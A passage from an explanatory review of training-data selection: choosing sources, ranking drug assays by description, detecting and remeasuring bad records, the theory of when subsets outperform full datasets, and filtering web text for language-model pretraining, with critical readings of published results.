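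The formula uses the number of examples in each dataset, the variances and covariances of the inputs, the noise variances, and how the coefficients of the sources and target relate to one another. A simpler version needs only the size of the target's coefficients and the size of each model shift. The formula works because the random details of a large dataset mostly average out, so the error depends on these summaries. The formula can also include the noise a source adds to its data to protect individuals' privacy, which makes the data less useful.

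The derivation assumes that the relation is linear, that each dataset has more examples than inputs, and that both numbers are large. It requires that no input, or combination of inputs, varies far more or less than the rest. The simpler version also assumes that the model shifts have no preferred direction.

The method chooses sources greedily, each time adding the one that gives the lowest predicted error. Kovačević and colleagues tested it on two datasets with 100 target training examples each. The first task was predicting first-year grades at one tier of American law schools, with five other tiers as possible sources. The second was predicting house prices in one district of Beijing, with eight other districts as sources. The table shows the average percentage reduction in target error, compared with using no sources, when the sources added no privacy noise.

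| How sources were chosen | Law schools, one source | Law schools, three sources | Beijing, one source | Beijing, three sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted benefit | 2.41 | 3.05 | 2.15 | 4.40 |
| Random | 1.35 | 2.75 | 1.69 | 3.29 |
| Largest source | 1.32 | 2.88 | 1.70 | 3.11 |
| Lowest error on its own data | 0.94 | 2.72 | 1.65 | 3.17 |
| Greedy choice using the test set | 2.94 | 3.52 | 3.42 | 4.51 |

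The method beat the simple rules in every column. The last row uses the test labels, so no developer could achieve it in practice. The method came close to it only for Beijing with three sources. With one Beijing source, the method reduced the error by 2.15%, compared with 3.42% for the last row. For law schools, the advantage over random choice was clear with one source but small with three, when most methods probably found some of the same useful tiers. The Beijing margins of error were wide, at about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, so the ranking there is less certain. Even random choice reduced the error on average, so these experiments didn't test how well the formula avoids harmful sources.

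With heavy privacy noise (variance 16), choosing one source by predicted benefit lost its advantage for law schools. It reduced the error by 0.60%, compared with 0.62% for random choice and 0.66% for choosing the source with the lowest error on its own data. In Beijing it still did better than random choice, reducing the error by 1.40% compared with 1.06%.

The summaries in this test were also better than those many developers would have. The team estimated the coefficients and noise of every source and of the target from about half of each dataset, which it set aside without adding privacy noise. A hospital with only 100 labelled patients would have a much rougher estimate of its own coefficients. Published averages and covariances of the inputs wouldn't be enough either, because they contain no information about model shift.

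### Ranking sources by their descriptions

Drug-discovery databases contain thousands of small sources, and a new project may have no labels for its target. A laboratory planning an assay knows how it will run the experiment but not which molecules will be active. *AssayMatch*, by Vincent Fan and Regina Barzilay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the new assay's written description to choose training data from existing assays.

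The method begins with *data attribution*, which means estimating how much a training example changed a model's predictions. Retraining the model without each example would measure this directly, but would take one training run per molecule. Fan and Barzilay use TRAK, which approximates the effect from a small number of trained models. For a training molecule m and a test molecule m′, the TRAK score is positive if training on m improved the prediction for m′ and negative if it made the prediction worse.

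They average these scores to measure how useful assay A is for predicting the results of assay B:

score(A, B) = (1 / (|A|·|B|)) · Σ TRAK(m, m′)

The sum covers every pair of a molecule m in A and a molecule m′ in B, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of molecules in each assay. The two assays don't need to share any molecules. This is a great advantage in ChEMBL, where fewer than 0.5% of assay pairs share even one.

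The scores require the labels of assay B, which a new project doesn't have. Fan and Barzilay therefore train a small neural network to predict compatibility from the descriptions. A language model first converts each description into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each assay, they rank the others by attribution score and treat the top half as helpful and the bottom half as unhelpful. The network then adjusts the embeddings to minimise:

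L = max(0, d(assay, helpful) − d(assay, unhelpful) + 0.1)

Here d is the distance between two adjusted embeddings. The loss is zero only if the helpful assay is closer than the unhelpful one by at least 0.1. Tuning can separate assays whose descriptions are almost identical. In many of the pairs that moved furthest apart, the descriptions differed only in experimental conditions such as timing, which can change an IC50 substantially.

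For a new assay, the method ranks all the training assays by how similar their adjusted embeddings are to the new assay's. The developer then adds whole assays from the top of the list until the training set reaches the desired size.

Fan and Barzilay tested this on IC50 data for six proteins. For each protein, they put 90% of the assay descriptions in the training set and 10% in the test set, then picked ten test descriptions at random. They trained a separate model for each of the ten, using between 10% and 100% of the training data, to predict whether a molecule's IC50 was below 1 micromolar. They used two kinds of neural network: Chemprop, which represents a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and SMILES Transformer, which reads it as a string of characters. They repeated the experiment on 15 random splits, with five runs each.

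Both models performed better when trained without the lowest-ranked 10–20% of the data than when trained on everything, with best AUROCs of 78.58 out of 100 for Chemprop and 71.85 for SMILES Transformer. The margin was probably small, because models trained on the best-ranked 50–70% of the data already came close to the full-set scores. The main significance tests compare AssayMatch with untuned embeddings, not with training on the full set. A developer would also have to choose how much data to drop without labels for the new assay, whereas the best cut-off in the experiment was known only from the test results.

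The advantage was much larger for small training sets. With 10% or 20% of the data, models trained on AssayMatch's selection scored more than 5 points higher than models trained on randomly chosen assays. Both selections were the same size, so the difference can't be due to the amount of data.

Fan and Barzilay summarised performance using the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average AUROC across the different amounts of training data. Over all six proteins, Chemprop's area was 74.63 with AssayMatch, 74.12 with untuned text embeddings and 72.02 with random choice. For SMILES Transformer, the figures were 69.59, 68.64 and 67.03. Most of Chemprop's improvement over random choice came from the untuned text embeddings, and tuning them added about half a point.

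The results for individual proteins were mixed:

| Protein | Chemprop, AssayMatch | Chemprop, untuned | SMILES Transformer, AssayMatch | SMILES Transformer, untuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CYP3A4, a liver enzyme | 74.04 | 74.03 | 68.03 | 66.73 |
| hERG, a heart channel | 72.76 | 73.32 | 69.23 | 68.03 |
| EGFR, a kinase | 81.18 | 77.83 | 76.35 | 74.57 |
| Acetylcholinesterase, a nerve enzyme | 73.82 | 75.68 | 71.00 | 71.54 |
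| HIV reverse transcriptase | 74.92 | 73.45 | 69.51 | 68.95 |
| VEGFR2, a kinase | 71.09 | 70.40 | 63.43 | 61.99 |

AssayMatch scored higher than the untuned embeddings in nine of the twelve comparisons. It scored lower on acetylcholinesterase with both networks and on hERG with Chemprop. Six of the wins were statistically significant, but the only significant loss was the 1.86-point one on acetylcholinesterase with Chemprop. The largest win was on EGFR with Chemprop, where the untuned embeddings did worse than random choice, which scored 78.59.

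The attribution scores partly explain the losses. For acetylcholinesterase, the untuned embeddings matched the attribution scores better than for any other protein, and tuning made the match slightly worse. For hERG, the untuned embeddings matched worst, and tuning barely helped. Before using the tuned embeddings, a developer could check whether tuning improves the match by comparing the attribution scores of the assays that the tuned and untuned embeddings select from a held-out part of the existing data.

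Selecting by simple metadata also worked fairly well. Fan and Barzilay selected every training assay with the same label as the test assay in the BioAssay Ontology, a standard classification of experiments. This kept 51.1% of the data on average, while AssayMatch reached the same performance with only 30–40%. Selecting by label doesn't let a developer choose the size of the training set, but it requires no attribution scores or tuning.

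The method needs many assays with informative descriptions. Some ChEMBL entries contain little more than the protein's name and the word "inhibition", so their embeddings capture almost no detail about the assay. The method also ignores the molecules in each assay, so an assay with a well-matched description may still cover the wrong kind of chemistry. And because the method ranks each assay separately, it may fill a small training set with assays that provide much the same information.

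## Removing or remeasuring individual examples

A source can be good apart from a few bad records. Suppose a laboratory supplies 10,000 potency values and 300 of them are wrong because someone used the wrong unit. Dropping all the laboratory's data would lose 9,700 good values, while finding the 300 bad ones would let a developer convert, remeasure or remove them. This works only if the errors are limited to particular records. If every value from the laboratory is 0.5 log units too high, no single one stands out, and the developer has to correct them all by the same amount instead.

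### Finding bad records

The check that takes the least effort is a *validity rule*, which flags values that are impossible or that contradict each other. *Confidence-Based Materials Data Quality Assessment via Domain Knowledge and Graph-Structured Learning* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to data on crystals. Crystals have 230 possible types of symmetry, so a record with type number 231 must be wrong. The paper's database stores the dimensions of each crystal's repeating unit in two forms, and a mismatch of more than 5% counts as an error.

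Some rules only describe what is usual. In a table of alloys, a range check flagged a metal recorded as stretching by 130% before breaking. Metals can stretch by more than 100%, so the value may be correct.

Comparing duplicate measurements is a second way to find suspect examples. In *Evaluating Drug–Drug Interactions by Constructing Advanced Machine Learning Models*, Carey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found 89 published potencies for the heart drug verapamil against P-gp, a protein that pumps drugs out of cells. The average pIC50 was 5.99 and the highest was 8.53, about 350 times as potent. The highest value may be an error, but the measurements came from 21 cell lines, so it could also be a correct result from an unusual experiment. Liang and colleagues found alloys with the same recorded composition and test temperature whose strengths ranged from 630 to 2,220 megapascals. Differences in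 processing could explain this range, but the table didn't record them.

Most records have no duplicate, so the developer has to compare them with a model's prediction. *Out-of-fold prediction error* does this as follows:

1. Run five-fold cross-validation, keeping duplicates in the same part, so that every record has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
2. Calculate the difference between each record's label and its prediction.
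3. Rank the records by the size of this difference, and check those at the top against the original documents.

The prediction has to come from a model that was not trained on the record, because a flexible model can fit a wrong label in its training data. Liang and colleagues used this check on the alloys. One record listed a stretch of 55%, while a model that averages the most similar alloys predicted about 12%. They treat such a gap as a reason to inspect the record, not as proof that it is wrong. A model can also predict a correct record badly if its training data contains nothing similar.

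*Confident learning* adapts this idea to categorical labels. It uses out-of-fold probabilities and sets each label's threshold to the average probability the model gives that label among records that carry it. A record is suspect if the probability of some other label reaches that other label's threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for "sick" and 0.9 for "healthy". A patient labelled healthy with a 0.65 probability of being sick is suspect, but a patient labelled sick with a 0.8 probability of being healthy is not. Separate thresholds account for a model that is generally less confident about one label than the other. A correct "sick" label can still be flagged if the patient has a rare form of the disease and the model wrongly gives a high probability of "healthy".

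Both methods detect labels that disagree with the pattern in the rest of the data. If a hospital makes the same mistake on every similar patient, the model learns the mistake, and its predictions agree with the wrong labels.

An *influence function* estimates how far one record moves the fitted model, without retraining. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, give the standard definition:

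ψ(x, y) = −H⁻¹·∇L(θ; x, y)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on this record, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. H measures the average curvature of the loss over all records. Removing one of n records changes the parameters by about −ψ/n. For a simple average, ψ is the reading minus the average. If 50 readings average 10 and one of them is 20, removing it lowers the average by about 10/50, or 0.2.

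To estimate the effect on the target, the developer also needs the gradient of the loss on a validation set, ∇L_val:

change in validation loss ≈ −(1/n)·∇L_valᵀψ

A negative result means removing the record should help. This is data attribution for a single record, whereas AssayMatch averaged such scores over whole assays.

A record can have a large influence without being wrong. In linear regression, influence depends on both the size of the model's error on a record and how unusual the record's inputs are, so a correct record from a rare patient can have a large influence. If the validation set has no similar patients, the influence estimate can miss the record's benefit. Statisticians also use influence to choose which records to keep, because influential records often carry the most information.

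Removing rare but correct records can make a model less accurate. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (Inane, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theory by Vitaly Feldman about data with many small subgroups. A model may have only one example to learn from for a given subgroup, and these subgroups together can make up a large share of the test cases. If 20% of a hospital's patients belong to groups that each appear once in the training data, a filter that removes every isolated record could worsen the predictions for all of those patients.

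### When a smaller set beats the full one

Suppose a hospital has 50 blood readings with a variance of 1 and 50 with a variance of 9, all centred on the true value. The table shows the expected squared error of a plain average.

| Readings kept | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- |
| All 100 | 0.050 |
| The 50 precise readings | 0.020 |
| 40 precise and 10 noisy readings | 0.052 |
| 50 chosen at random | 0.100 |

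Perfect selection more than halves the error. But if a fifth of the selected readings are noisy, the result is slightly worse than keeping all the readings. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance would reduce the error to 0.018 without discarding any.

Selection can also help when every label is correct. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. A preliminary model ranks the training examples by distance from its own boundary, from hard (close) to easy (far). The developer then trains a new model on a fraction of the ranked examples.

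With plenty of data, keeping the hard examples works better than keeping a random set of the same size, because hard examples show exactly where the boundary between classes lies. Keeping the easy examples is better when data is scarce, because the model first needs to learn roughly where that boundary is. If examples are chosen at random, error falls in inverse proportion to the number kept. With the best selection, it can fall exponentially with that number, provided the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the starting dataset grows.

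That result requires an almost perfect ranking. If the preliminary model's boundary is 10 degrees off, it misclassifies 10/180 of cases, or 5.6%, and even with abundant data, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further improvement. If the boundary is 20 degrees off, it misclassifies 11% of cases and the limit rises to 46%. Real rankings are far from perfect. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, Sorscher and colleagues could discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, but only with the best few of the scores they tested. Discarding images by any of the scores also made rare classes rarer, which hurt performance until they rebalanced the classes.

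Kolossov and colleagues studied how to choose examples before paying for their labels. For example, in a regression with one input spread evenly between −1 and 1, the half of the examples with the most extreme inputs contains 87.5% of the information about the slope. Using only that half multiplies the squared error of the slope by 1.14, while using a random half would double it.

The full set is still best in this regression, but Kolossov and colleagues prove that a selected set can beat it in other cases. When they classified 34,345 images, selection kept the error close to that of the full set with as little as 40% of the images, and sometimes made it lower than the full set's. A helper model trained on 1,472 other images selected about as well as one trained on 14,720. These methods never use the labels, so they can't find wrong ones.

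*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) adds label quality to the theory. The training labels come from a labeller whose decision boundary may be tilted away from the true one. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries, the share of wrong labels is arccos(ρ)/π, so a ρ of 0.9 means 14% are wrong. These errors are systematic, so they act as model shift. Under the theory, a nearly perfect selector should keep hard examples when the labels are good and easy ones when they are poor.

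They then simulated small and large datasets with good and poor labels, and compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones. Using all the data was best in three of the four cases. Keeping a small set of hard examples was best only when data was abundant and every label was correct.

With poor labels, this comparison tested only the rule that keeps hard examples, although the theory favours keeping easy ones there. The published settings for the case where selection helped, which had perfect labels, are also inconsistent. They place the selector's boundary exactly on the true boundary and 60 degrees from the labeller's, but with perfect labels those two boundaries are the same. The size of the gain in that case is therefore uncertain.

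In an ImageNet experiment that fits the general pattern, keeping easy examples worked better with 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better with 1.2 million. But the labels came from a model trained on the same number of images, so label quality rose with the amount of data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the theory to language models trained on worked solutions to math problems. In earlier research, a model trained on 1,000 selected solutions scored 56.7% on a 2024 competition, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3%, a difference of one question out of 30. On harder questions, another team's model scored 28.4% after training on 1,000 examples and 64.9% after training on a million from a different collection.

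Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Advancement or Acceleration?* that if the training data and the target have the same distribution, selection can only help a model reach the same performance with fewer examples. Once data is unlimited, no selection can beat the full set. A lasting gain requires a difference between the training data and the target that selection can reduce, such as systematically wrong labels.

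In their simulations without such a difference, selection did not help even when data was limited, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues found a case where it did. The two teams used different selectors, which may explain the disagreement.

Wang and colleagues suggest a test that a developer can run before building a filter. The developer trains a model on all the data and subtracts its loss on the training data from its loss on the target data. The developer then calculates the same gap for a reference model that never trained on this data, because one dataset may be harder to predict than the other. If the two gaps clearly differ, this suggests that selection could bring a lasting gain. If they are nearly equal, it suggests that selection won't, though the test can miss some differences between the datasets.

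Even when a good subset exists, a developer may be unable to find it. Inane and colleagues construct problems in which only some rare subgroups will matter in the target, and the data don't reveal which. Someone who knew could keep a small, accurate training set. With n training examples and v validation examples, any method that keeps a fraction λ of the data, for λ below one third, has an expected error on at least one of these problems of at least:

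(λ(⅓ − λ)²/264)·n/(n + v)

This floor approaches zero only if the validation set is much larger than the training set, in which case the developer could train on the validation data instead. But the floor is never higher than about 0.00002, and at the λ that gives this maximum, the constructed problem has about 69 billion possible labels. The theorem rules out a method that works on every problem, but it gives little evidence about how selection performs on ordinary data.

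### Two tests of filtering

Bluntzer, Tilly and Brunken (2026), in *ChemReporter*, tested light filtering on models that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. They started with about 1.6 million computed molecular structures and applied three rules:

- The forces on all the atoms must add up to almost zero, as they should in an isolated molecule.
- No atom may experience a force above 15 electronvolts per ångström.
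- The bonds must be chemically plausible, so a carbon atom can't have five neighbours.

The rules removed about 6,000 structures, less than 0.4%. Bluntzer and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network, MACE and ViSNet, on the full and filtered sets, with two random starting points for each. The table shows the average errors, in thousandths of an electronvolt for energy and thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström for force. Root mean squared error gives extra weight to large errors.

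| Error | MACE, full | MACE, filtered | ViSNet, full | ViSNet, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force, mean absolute | 17.9 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Force, root mean squared | 36.0 | 34.4 | 32.6 | 31.5 |
| Energy, mean absolute | 33.1 | 33.0 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| Energy, root mean squared | 59.7 | 62.0 | 51.0 | 46.2 |

Force errors fell by 3–5% for both networks, a useful gain for such a small change. The energy results are less consistent, and two runs per network are too few to tell whether MACE's worse result is real.

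All 100,000 validation structures had passed the same three rules. The experiment therefore shows that the discarded structures didn't help on ordinary molecules, but not whether they would have helped on molecules with unusually strong forces. Bluntzer and colleagues deliberately used this validation data for both models because they wanted to measure accuracy on realistic structures. They also warn against using filters to remove valid structures that are merely hard for a model to predict.

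Liang and colleagues tested filtering on much worse data. They took 10,000 crystal records and corrupted half of them, giving some extreme or impossible values, some contradictory dimensions, and others a mixture of errors. They also added large random errors to the corrupted records' labels, which give the energy released or absorbed when the crystal forms. They then trained gradient-boosted trees on all the records and tested the models on clean records. They repeated the experiment with MACE on about 2,260 crystals. The table gives R², averaged over five repeats.

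| Training records | R², boosted trees | R², MACE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, before corruption | 0.657 | 0.939 |
| All, half corrupted | 0.538 | 0.590 |
| Kept by the validity rules | 0.616 | 0.880 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 0.477 | 0.272 |
| Kept by isolation forest | 0.540 | 0.659 |
| Kept by principal component analysis | 0.507 | 0.574 |

The rules kept about half the records and recovered 66% of the lost R² for the trees and 83% for MACE. A random selection of the same size did far worse, so the gain came from which records the rules kept. Training on the full corrupted dataset also gave better results than training on a random half of it, so more data helped even when half of it was corrupt.

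The last two rows use general-purpose outlier detectors that use no knowledge of crystals. Isolation forest flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and principal component analysis flags those that don't follow the main patterns of variation. Filtering with principal component analysis made the trees worse than no filtering. A version of the rules that also compared each record with similar ones was slightly better at ranking bad records but didn't improve predictions.

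The artificial errors suited the rules unusually well. Several were exactly the violations that the rules test for, and the rules flagged almost every corrupted record. Every record with a wrong label also had corrupted inputs, so the rules could flag it without checking the label. In real data, a record with a wrong label often has normal inputs. Liang and colleagues also set the cut-off using a separate set in which they knew which records were corrupt, and a developer usually wouldn't know that.

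The rules also removed about 300 of the 5,000 sound records, or 6%. Sound records make up a larger share of removals when errors are rare. With 10% of the records corrupted, the published scores imply a similar false-alarm rate if the rules still caught every bad record, so more than a third of the removed records would have been sound. If only 1% were corrupted, the same rate would mean that about six out of seven removed records were sound.

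### Remeasuring suspect values

Remeasuring a suspect value can show whether it is wrong, and it keeps the example in the training set. Carey and colleagues did this for P-gp and BCRP, two proteins that pump drugs out of cells. They had trained models on published potencies for 1,302 and 1,010 compounds, respectively. Some training compounds had very different potencies from others with similar structures, which caused large prediction errors for those similar compounds. The team remeasured eight such outliers, four for each protein.

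Most of the published values indicated far greater potency than the new ones, with an average difference of 395-fold, or 2.6 log units. In the earlier audit of ChEMBL, most pairs of values proved invalid at a gap of 2.5 log units, just below this average. One or two extreme compounds can strongly affect such an average. The team also used its own cells and procedures, so some of the difference may reflect the protocol rather than a mistake in the original work.

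Predictions improved after Carey and colleagues replaced the old values. The error fell from about 160-fold to 3.6-fold for the gout drug febuxostat, and from about 120-fold to 1.5-fold for another compound, ONT-093. Updating febuxostat's value alone raised R² on the BCRP test set from 0.58 to 0.62.

That is a large effect for one compound, but it could occur without the model improving in general. The test set had about 150 compounds, and if the model's typical error on them was about 0.6 log units, as in cross-validation, correcting a single 200-fold error would be enough to raise R² by 0.04. The study describes febuxostat as a training compound but also reports the model's error on it. If that error counted towards the test score, some of the gain came from changing the reference value used to score the model.

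The eight compounds were also chosen because they caused large errors, so they can't show how many of the other published values are wrong, and the 395-fold difference can't be used to estimate the error in a typical record. Even if all the measurements had only random error, the most extreme values would tend to move closer to the rest when someone repeated them.

A developer who remeasures suspect records can also remeasure a random sample of records that no check flagged. If the values for 20 suspect compounds change 100-fold and those for 20 random ones barely change, the checks are finding real errors. If the random ones all shift by a similar amount in the same direction, the laboratories probably differ by an offset, which the developer can subtract without remeasuring the rest.

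## Choosing and filtering web data for pretraining

Nobody can check 200 billion web documents by hand, so developers who train language models on web text filter it automatically. Research since 2023 has reached conflicting conclusions about how much to discard.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. The label is simply the token that comes next, so people don't have to label the text, and almost any website can be a source. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and built a public testbed for comparing ways to filter them.

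Pretraining data is now chosen to improve performance on many tasks at once, because people use the same model to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Li and colleagues test each model on 53 tasks. Their main measure, the Core score, is the average accuracy on 22 of these tasks, rescaled so that 0 means no better than random guessing and 100 means every answer is correct.

The best text to train on depends on the tasks the model is tested on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. Its developers trained models with 7 billion parameters on the top-ranked tenth of the text. Training on pages similar to MMLU, a set of exam questions, gave 53.0% accuracy on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Training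 on pages similar to HellaSwag gave 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### A filtering pipeline, step by step

**Text extraction.** The developer first has to separate a page's text from its code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these include menus and copyright notices, which make them about twice as long. Replacing them with the output of a stricter extraction tool raised the Core score of Li and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter models from 20.7 to 24.1.

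**Rules.** Simple rules then remove pages that aren't in English, repeat themselves or lack common words such as "the" and "of". Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl survives each rule:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
| --- | --- |
| Common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
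| These and similar rules together (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

**Deduplication.** Many web pages are copies of others. Li and colleagues' tool splits text into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and keeps a compact record of the runs it has processed. It removes a paragraph or document if more than 80% of its runs have appeared before. In a smaller experiment, an earlier version of this method removed 26% of the tokens and raised the Core score from 24.7 to 26.8.

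Deduplication still left many near-copies, partly because Li and colleagues split the crawl into 100 parts and deduplicated each separately. A different deduplication method would have removed another 85% of the documents in the finished dataset. The remaining copies didn't seem to harm the models, but much of the dataset's 3.8 trillion tokens is near-duplicate text.

A developer can filter web data by training a **quality classifier** to distinguish a reference set of good documents from ordinary web pages, then scoring every page and keeping those above a threshold. Li and colleagues trained fastText, a fast classifier based on words and pairs of words, on 200,000 good documents and 200,000 ordinary pages. The table shows how the reference set and threshold affected 7-billion-parameter models.

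| Reference set | Share kept | Core score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no classifier) | 100% | 38.3 |
| Answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit | 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |

A classifier trained to find text like Wikipedia gave worse results than using no classifier. Human judgement was also a poor guide to choosing a filter. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to rate about 500 documents. The filter that agreed best with their ratings produced a model with a Core score of about 28.5, while several fastText filters that agreed less produced models that scored above 31.

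Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer an explanation of what these classifiers select. An ideal classifier ranks a document x by the ratio

r(x) = p_reference(x) / p_web(x)

where the two terms are how common such a document is in the reference set and on the web. Suppose recipes make up 4% of both, while physics explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. Recipes have a ratio of 1 and physics explanations have a ratio of 100, so a strict filter keeps the physics and drops the recipes, even though recipes are four times as common in the reference set.

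Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on school science questions. But for most reference sets, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The classifier helped mainly by removing text typical of the web crawl. A developer who chose the threshold by how well the model predicts the reference set would therefore often filter too lightly to get the best accuracy on the science questions.

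### Adding sources: the findings of 2023 and 2024

Developers often combine web text with sources such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers. In 2023, the best evidence favoured keeping nearly all of these sources. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. They sorted the sources into nine groups, then trained one model on all of them and nine others that each left out a different group. They then trained each model further on questions and answers and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets.

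| Group removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2% |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% |
| Code and maths | 19% | −0.1% |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2% |
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4% |

The amount of data removed doesn't explain the order. Removing books, which made up only 7% of the Pile, mattered more than removing code, which made up 19% and hardly mattered. Topic doesn't fully explain it either. Removing biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, as expected. But removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered those scores by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many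 subjects that they include much of what the specialised sources contain.

They recommended including as many sources as possible. The evidence for including the smaller sources is weak, though, because they trained each model only once, and changes of a few tenths of a percent could easily be chance.

A year later, Li and colleagues found a case where adding sources hurt. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on about 29 billion tokens, either all from Common Crawl or two-thirds from Common Crawl and one-third from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub. They repeated this with four versions of the web text.

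| Web text | Core score, web only | Core score, with other sources | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web text | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

Adding other sources to the strictly filtered web text lowered the score even when those sources were filtered too. Li and colleagues applied their quality classifier to four of the sources and added each one separately. The score fell from 31.7 to 31.5 with arXiv, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with GitHub.

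These drops are small. In another experiment with models of this size, Li and colleagues treated a one-point difference as normal variation, and they acknowledge that they didn't study variation between runs enough. All five additions lowered the score, but the last four were compared with the same baseline run. If that run scored unusually high by chance, all four additions would look harmful. There is good evidence that these sources stopped helping, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

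The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens in their main experiment, so the added sources replaced a third of the web text. A source then helps only if its tokens are more useful than those they replace. The gain shrank as the web text improved and disappeared with the strictest filtering. The Pile's web text had only basic filtering, so its books and other sources were compared with lower-quality text.

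The choice of tasks matters too. Neither study's main score is a good measure of programming ability, and both studies found little use for code. Li and colleagues wanted their final 7-billion-parameter model to be good at code and maths, so they added datasets for both when they trained it.

Scale may be a third reason. A developer who needs 29 billion training tokens can take them all from the best web text, but one who needs 15 trillion will run out and have to choose between new books and web pages already used several times in training. Neither study varied these three factors separately, so neither can show how much each contributed.

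### Filtering for quality and toxicity

Longpre and colleagues also tested filters on C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. Their quality classifier, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, helped most when it removed little text. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the text raised the average question-answering score by 2.5%, while removing 54% raised it by only 0.7%. But scores on questions about books fell at every threshold, by up to 6.7%, even though the classifier rates books highly.

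Longpre and colleagues also scored each document for toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates whether readers would find text obscene, insulting or threatening. Removing the most toxic 39% of the text lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. They suggest that the loss of data may be responsible, but the quality filter removed more text and still improved the score, so the loss of data alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

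Models trained on data from the strictest toxicity filters wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The models best at recognising it were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents. A company building a content-moderation system might therefore want text that a company building a chatbot would discard. Removing books from the Pile produced a similar trade-off, reducing toxic output by 6.2% and the ability to recognise toxicity by 1.3%. Web filters can also remove more text from some dialects and social groups than from others, which an average score may not show.

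The best quality threshold in this study kept 91% of the text, whereas Li and colleagues kept 10%. The two studies used different classifiers and had different amounts of text to choose from. C4 has about 160 billion tokens, so keeping a tenth would leave only 16 billion, which a long training run would have to repeat many times.

### Why the best filter depends on compute

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how much this repetition hurts CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image–caption pairs from the web. A popular filter kept the 10% whose captions best matched their images, about 12.8 million pairs.

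After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate across 18 tasks than the model trained on unfiltered data. After about 450 million, the model trained on unfiltered data was better. By then, the filtered-data model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, and the other model had seen each of its pairs three or four times.

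Goyal and colleagues describe the value of data with a standard formula for error after n examples:

error = a·nᵇ + d

Here d is the error that no amount of data removes, and b is negative. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. They assume that b shrinks each time the model sees the same data again, halving every τ passes:

b on pass k + 1 = b·(½)^(k/τ)

When they divided the pairs into tenths by quality, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. If τ were 4, the magnitude of the best tenth's b would fall from 0.18 to 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09 over the next four passes, so by the fifth pass, new data from the fourth-best tenth would be more useful. This is close to their finding that the best tenth's value dropped below the fourth-best's after four passes.

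Their formula predicted that ImageNet results would be best when keeping the top 10% of the data for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. They fitted the formula to each tenth of the data separately, but it also predicted the results for combinations of tenths well.

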